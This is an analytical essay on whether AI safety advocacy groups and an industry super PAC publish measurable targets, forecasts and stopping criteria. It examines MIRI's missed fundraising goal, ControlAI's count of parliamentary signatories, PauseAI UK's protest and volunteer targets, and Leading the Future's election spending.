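No large funder seems to have announced a new practice for monitoring AI governance grants in 2026, though funders could learn more from one now than before. Open Philanthropy's staff used to make about one forecast for every $1 million they granted. At that rate, granting $1 billion a year would produce about 1,000 forecasts a year, more than the roughly 400 needed to check calibration at every level of confidence.

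New donors will also have a conflict of interest that written criteria could help to expose. Someone whose fortune is in one AI company's shares might support a campaign for safety laws, then lose enthusiasm when a bill would expose that company to fines. Suppose the donor and the campaign agreed on a test for renewing the grant before the bill appeared. If the campaign passes, the donor can still refuse to renew, but will find it harder to blame the campaign's performance.

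## What AI policy and advocacy organizations have committed to in public

Groups that ask the public for money have to say something about how they will use it, while foundations can keep their criteria private. Some AI policy groups have published targets and deadlines, and two of those below have published probabilities, but none seems to have published a kill criterion for its own work.

PauseAI and ControlAI are mass campaigns that want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. PauseAI has an undated roadmap, and its British chapter described its plans in *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026). *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) sets out what ControlAI would do with far more money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which moved from technical research to warning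 about superintelligence, published its plans for 2026 with a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). GovAI, which studies AI policy and trains people to work on it, listed its priorities in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). On the industry side, Georgia CEO reprinted the launch announcement of the super PAC network Leading the Future as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

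| Group and date of document | Goal | Number and deadline | Probability | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, undated | Build a movement for a pause in AI development | Lists of activities for €0, €200,000, €600,000 and €1.2 million; no deadline | None found | None found |
| PauseAI UK, spring 2026 | A global pause | A protest at least twice as large as February's, within about six months; 10,000 dedicated volunteers | 20% for the volunteers | None found |
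| ControlAI, undated (about April 2026) | An international ban on superintelligence | 2 million supporters within a year, given $50 million a year | About 10% for the ban with $50 million a year, 30% with $500 million | None found |
| MIRI, December 2025 | An international halt to the race to superintelligence | $6 million in donations by December 31, 2025 | None found | None found |
| GovAI, early 2026 | A larger presence in Washington, broader training programs and new research areas | None found | None found | None found |
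| Leading the Future, August 2025 | Elect "pro-innovation candidates" | Over $100 million to spend; work in four states to begin in 2025 | None found | None found |
| Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Secure AI Project, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The last row is the weakest evidence in the table, because any of its five groups may have targets in a grant application or a hard-to-find document. The first three work on legislation, so they could write criteria more easily than any other group in the table.

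### MIRI misses a target and says so

The most specific commitment with a known result is a fundraising target. On December 1, 2025, MIRI asked for $6 million by midnight on December 31. It had $10 million and wanted about $16 million in reserve, enough for two years at the $8 million or so it expected to spend in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million.

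MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, or $3.4 million with the matching grant, which was 57 percent of the target. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI repeated the original figure and acknowledged that it had missed the deadline. It also called the fundraiser its largest ever, though that wasn't the target. Other groups could report missed criteria the same way.

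MIRI's goals for influencing policy are much less specific. It planned to hire more people, experiment with ways to alert the public, and turn its draft international agreement into proposals that politicians could use. It published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and wrote in December, "It seems early to confidently assess the book's impact". That was reasonable after three months, but MIRI gave no date for assessing the impact.

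MIRI could easily have set a milestone. Several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book affected their thinking, and MIRI noted that it did not yet know how far this would lead to action. A milestone might be that, by the end of 2026, one of those members introduces a resolution calling for an international halt. MIRI also wanted to hire somebody to measure which kinds of communication work, and writing such milestones would be a good first task for that person.

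### ControlAI counts lawmakers

Miotti and colleagues complain that people working on AI risk rarely write down what success means. ControlAI chooses intermediate goals it can count, mainly how many lawmakers sign its statement and how many times lawmakers it has briefed speak publicly about extinction from AI. It also defines staff spending time on other issues, such as job losses, as one kind of failure.

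The first count has grown quickly. ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. It had over 20 supporters when it published *The Direct Institutional Plan* in March 2025, and more than 110 by the time of its *2025 Impact report*. By May 5, 2026, it had 125, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*. Members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI wrote that assessment and let ControlAI comment on a draft, both of which they disclose.

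ControlAI doesn't seem to have announced a target or a deadline for signatures, so there is no preset standard for judging its 125 signatories. lgonza instead compares the result with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But only 93 of ControlAI's signatories sit in the Westminster Parliament, and about half of those are in the House of Lords. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year, nearly twice as many members of the Commons as ControlAI and in less time, though it had a more familiar cause and well-connected leaders. Still, ControlAI looks much faster or rather slower than other campaigns depending on whom one counts, and nobody had decided that beforehand.

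It is also unclear how much closer the signatures bring ControlAI to its goal, since they may measure progress on the easier part of its plan. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, so a lawmaker could sign it and still vote against a ban on superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues write that the executive branch would have to negotiate a ban, yet most signatories are ordinary legislators. For the fifteen months to the end of 2025, lgonza found about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister, compared with at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry.

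In its 2025 plan, ControlAI said it would next ask the executive branch to take a stance and propose its own draft AI bill. It later briefed the prime minister's office, and a supporter in Parliament proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by May 2026. In its 2026 plan, ControlAI again listed outreach to the executive branch, as something it would do more of with a larger budget. The summary of its impact report covers briefings, supporters, debates and hearings, but not the draft bill. A date in the 2025 plan would have given ControlAI an obvious reason to report what happened to the draft bill.

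One earlier campaign had a clearer endpoint. In autumn 2023, ControlAI tried to stop the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit from endorsing "scaling policies", which let developers keep building more powerful models if they meet certain safety conditions. ControlAI claims in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* to have "ensured" that the summit's statement did not endorse these policies. The result matches the goal in the campaign's title, but ControlAI's claim to have caused it is much harder to accept, because more than two dozen governments negotiated the statement and the group was only weeks old.

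### A 10 percent chance of a ban

ControlAI's plan first appeared on a discussion forum as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Two of its three authors separately guessed that the chance of a ban would be about 10 percent with $50 million a year and 30 percent with $500 million. They said in a footnote that the figures came mostly from "gut feeling".

One reader asked for a forecasting record, such as past annual reports in which ControlAI had accurately predicted its costs and results. Another thought this was too much to ask, since forecasting skill may have little to do with running a nonprofit well. That may be so, but a donor who gives because of the 10 percent figure is relying on the forecast as well as the management. The authors changed the title.

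The forecast can be scored only if ControlAI gets the money, and even then the deadline is only "the next few years". The footnote's list of six barriers that the authors considered is more useful. For the overall chance to be 10 percent, ControlAI's chance of passing each barrier, given that it had passed the ones before, would have to average about 68 percent (0.68<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.1). An average of 50 percent would make the overall chance 1.6 percent. One author had begun to estimate the barriers separately but went back to a gut estimate, worried that adding more barriers would lower the total arbitrarily.

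Although the worry about the total is fair, donors would still learn from the separate estimates. One barrier is that the issue must become one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries. ControlAI could name a poll and a date for this, and donors would find out whether it had passed the barrier long before any government agreed to a ban.

The target of 2 million supporters has a different weakness, because ControlAI could reach it while hardly increasing the pressure on lawmakers. When ControlAI asked its 180,000 email subscribers to contact a lawmaker, about 2 percent did, or 3,600 people. The authors assume that this rate would not fall by a factor of ten as the list grew. If it fell almost that far, 2 million subscribers would produce little more than 4,000 responses. A target for the number of people who contact lawmakers would avoid this problem.

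### Twice as large as what?

PauseAI UK has set a rough deadline for holding a protest "at least twice as large" as its February 2026 march through London, which it held with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. PauseAI UK counted about 300 people at that march, and Pull the Plug counted about 500. In the comments on the post, Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, also considered a figure of 150 for PauseAI's share of the crowd, but thought it a bit low. The target could therefore be 300, 600 or 1,000 people, depending on which figure is doubled. The post gives 300 for February, so 600 is the natural reading, but PauseAI UK should also say whether another joint march would count.

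Miller says turnout always depends on how much work the organizers put in, so it is partly an output. A larger protest might mean that more people are worried about AI, or that the staff spent an extra month on publicity.

When a reader asked how realistic the goal of 10,000 dedicated volunteers was, Miller defined a dedicated volunteer as somebody who gives five hours a month, including time at events. Miller put the chance of reaching the goal at 20 percent with current staff and funding, or about 50 percent with ten staff. The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI. Miller prefers this to a calendar date because the group's growth will probably depend on AI progress, but donors might not learn whether the group succeeded until it is too late to act on the result.

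The number of volunteers allows an earlier check. About 100 were turning up fairly reliably when asked. If that number doubled every seven months, as PauseAI UK's protests very roughly have, it would reach 330 after a year and 10,000 after about four years. Miller warned readers not to take the seven months too seriously, but a group with 120 volunteers in spring 2027 would have good reason to lower its estimate.

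PauseAI's international roadmap is harder to check because the group periodically moves completed items to a list of achievements. The list includes 2,000 members in its online chat, 100 volunteers and 40 media appearances. Readers can't see when PauseAI set each goal or which goals it dropped. Its most exact deadline is for an annual report on its accounts, which it promised to produce within six months of the end of 2025.

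### Leading the Future never named a number

Leading the Future announced in 2025 that it would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, produce scorecards on legislation, and "make sure innovation wins". It did not say how many candidates it hoped to elect, or which law it wanted and by when.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the group described its main goal as electing candidates from both parties who support a federal AI policy, so that companies don't face different rules in each state. This is clearer, but many different candidates could meet it. The three Democrats it endorsed that month had all said that AI needs regulation. Even Micah Lasher's promise to pursue AI safety in Congress could arguably count as support for a federal policy.

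Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) noted in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone, so the number of winners is a poor measure of what the spending achieved. Safe seats would also have inflated that number, as with Fairshake. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

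Leading the Future could have set a better criterion based on the law it wants, such as Congress passing a law that overrides state AI rules by the end of 2027. Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the group's main donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the donors had no published test to apply, and the group finished the election with just over $20 million available for the next one.

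### Running out of money is not a kill criterion

PauseAI UK's funding deadline was much firmer than the deadline for its protest. PauseAI's international organization could fund it only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run and had no funding after that. Miller later wrote that supporters had given about £5,000 since the appeal, enough for 18 days. The Center for AI Policy had made a similar appeal the year before, with 30 days' notice.

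A funding threshold is the amount a group must raise by a certain date to carry on. It resembles a kill criterion because it has a number, a date and a consequence. It is also much harder to ignore, because a board can reinterpret a missed milestone but can't pay salaries without money. However, it measures how much money donors have and what they think of the group, and either can change while the group's work stays the same.

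MIRI's fundraiser shows how far funding can diverge from effectiveness. On December 31, 2025, it was $2.6 million short of its goal. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to close the gap, and soon afterwards Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together these gifts were about seven times what 350 donors had given in December, but MIRI can't have become seven times as effective in a few weeks. It also noted that cryptocurrency prices had been low, which may have reduced gifts from past supporters. If MIRI had promised to close unless it raised $6 million by the deadline, it would have closed shortly before the two large gifts arrived.

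(MIRI made no such promise. With $10 million in the bank it could have kept going for about 15 months without raising anything, so its target was only a threshold for hiring and starting new projects.)

Evaluators and donors can also disagree. Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the transition to superintelligent AI, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* to expand and to extend its funding from mid-December 2026 to June 2027. Longview and Coefficient Giving had both endorsed it to other donors. But Forethought's head explained that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient's giving, did not consider Forethought a good fit for its preferences. If Forethought had closed for lack of money, the closure would have been better evidence of one foundation's preferences than of the quality of Forethought's research.

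Donors' opinions are still some evidence, because a few donors investigate carefully. But a funding threshold counts money from careful and careless donors equally. In the hypothetical campaign, the director could raise the full $600,000 from an admirer in the same month that the committee chair refused to hear the bill.

Missing the threshold might not end the work. Miller expected PauseAI to continue in some form with or without funding, and nearly everyone who works on PauseAI internationally is a volunteer. The international roadmap includes a plan in case the group raises no additional money, but it doesn't set a level of membership or influence at which the group would give up.

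A group can make a funding appeal more informative by making part of the request depend on a result. PauseAI UK, for example, could have asked for £50,000 to cover six months and promised to ask for the rest only if at least 600 people came to its next protest. Donors would then have decided whether the plan was worth trying, and turnout at the protest would have given some evidence about whether to continue it.

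### The reasons groups give

None of these groups seems to have explained why it publishes no kill criterion, though some explain why they avoid firm predictions. PauseAI UK writes that it "cannot tell an exact story" of how a pause will happen. Miotti and colleagues call it "a fool's errand" to model the net effect of a campaign on the scale of $500 million. Forethought's head says it is unclear how to calculate the value of the group's research, and that its focus might change.

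These are good reasons to state low probabilities and wide ranges, but they don't explain the lack of a stopping condition. A group that is unsure whether its plan will work has more need to notice when it isn't working.

Somebody defending ControlAI's plan in the online discussion made a stronger argument. They said that everyone will die without a global ban on superintelligence, and that only mass awareness of the danger can bring one about, so it is necessary to pursue mass awareness whatever the odds of each step. If both premises are true, disappointing results could not justify giving up on the ban, but they could justify closing a particular group. If another organization could inform the public at half the cost, people who accept the argument should want ControlAI's money and staff to move there.

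Another reader argued that the plan could do harm, because warnings about AI had helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments that understood AI's power might also race to build it. A member of ControlAI replied that decisions in democratic institutions involve many more people, which should favor caution. ControlAI could set a tripwire that would require its leaders to review the plan if a government they had briefed announced a program to build superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI hopes to see public statements, hearings and steps toward negotiations. Such results could appear even while the plan was backfiring, because a government might hold hearings on superintelligence before deciding to build it.

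### What missing criteria don't prove

A group that has published no criteria may still have agreed on milestones with a funder, or have a rule in its board minutes that it doesn't want opponents to read. Groups can also stop work without a written rule. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, then decided to work only on extinction risk. MIRI gave up technical research as its main focus after about two decades. Neither seems to have published a condition for its change in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether the change came at the right time.

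Published numbers can also make a group look more accountable than it is. PauseAI's promise of an annual report is easy to check, but PauseAI could keep it every year without getting any closer to a pause.
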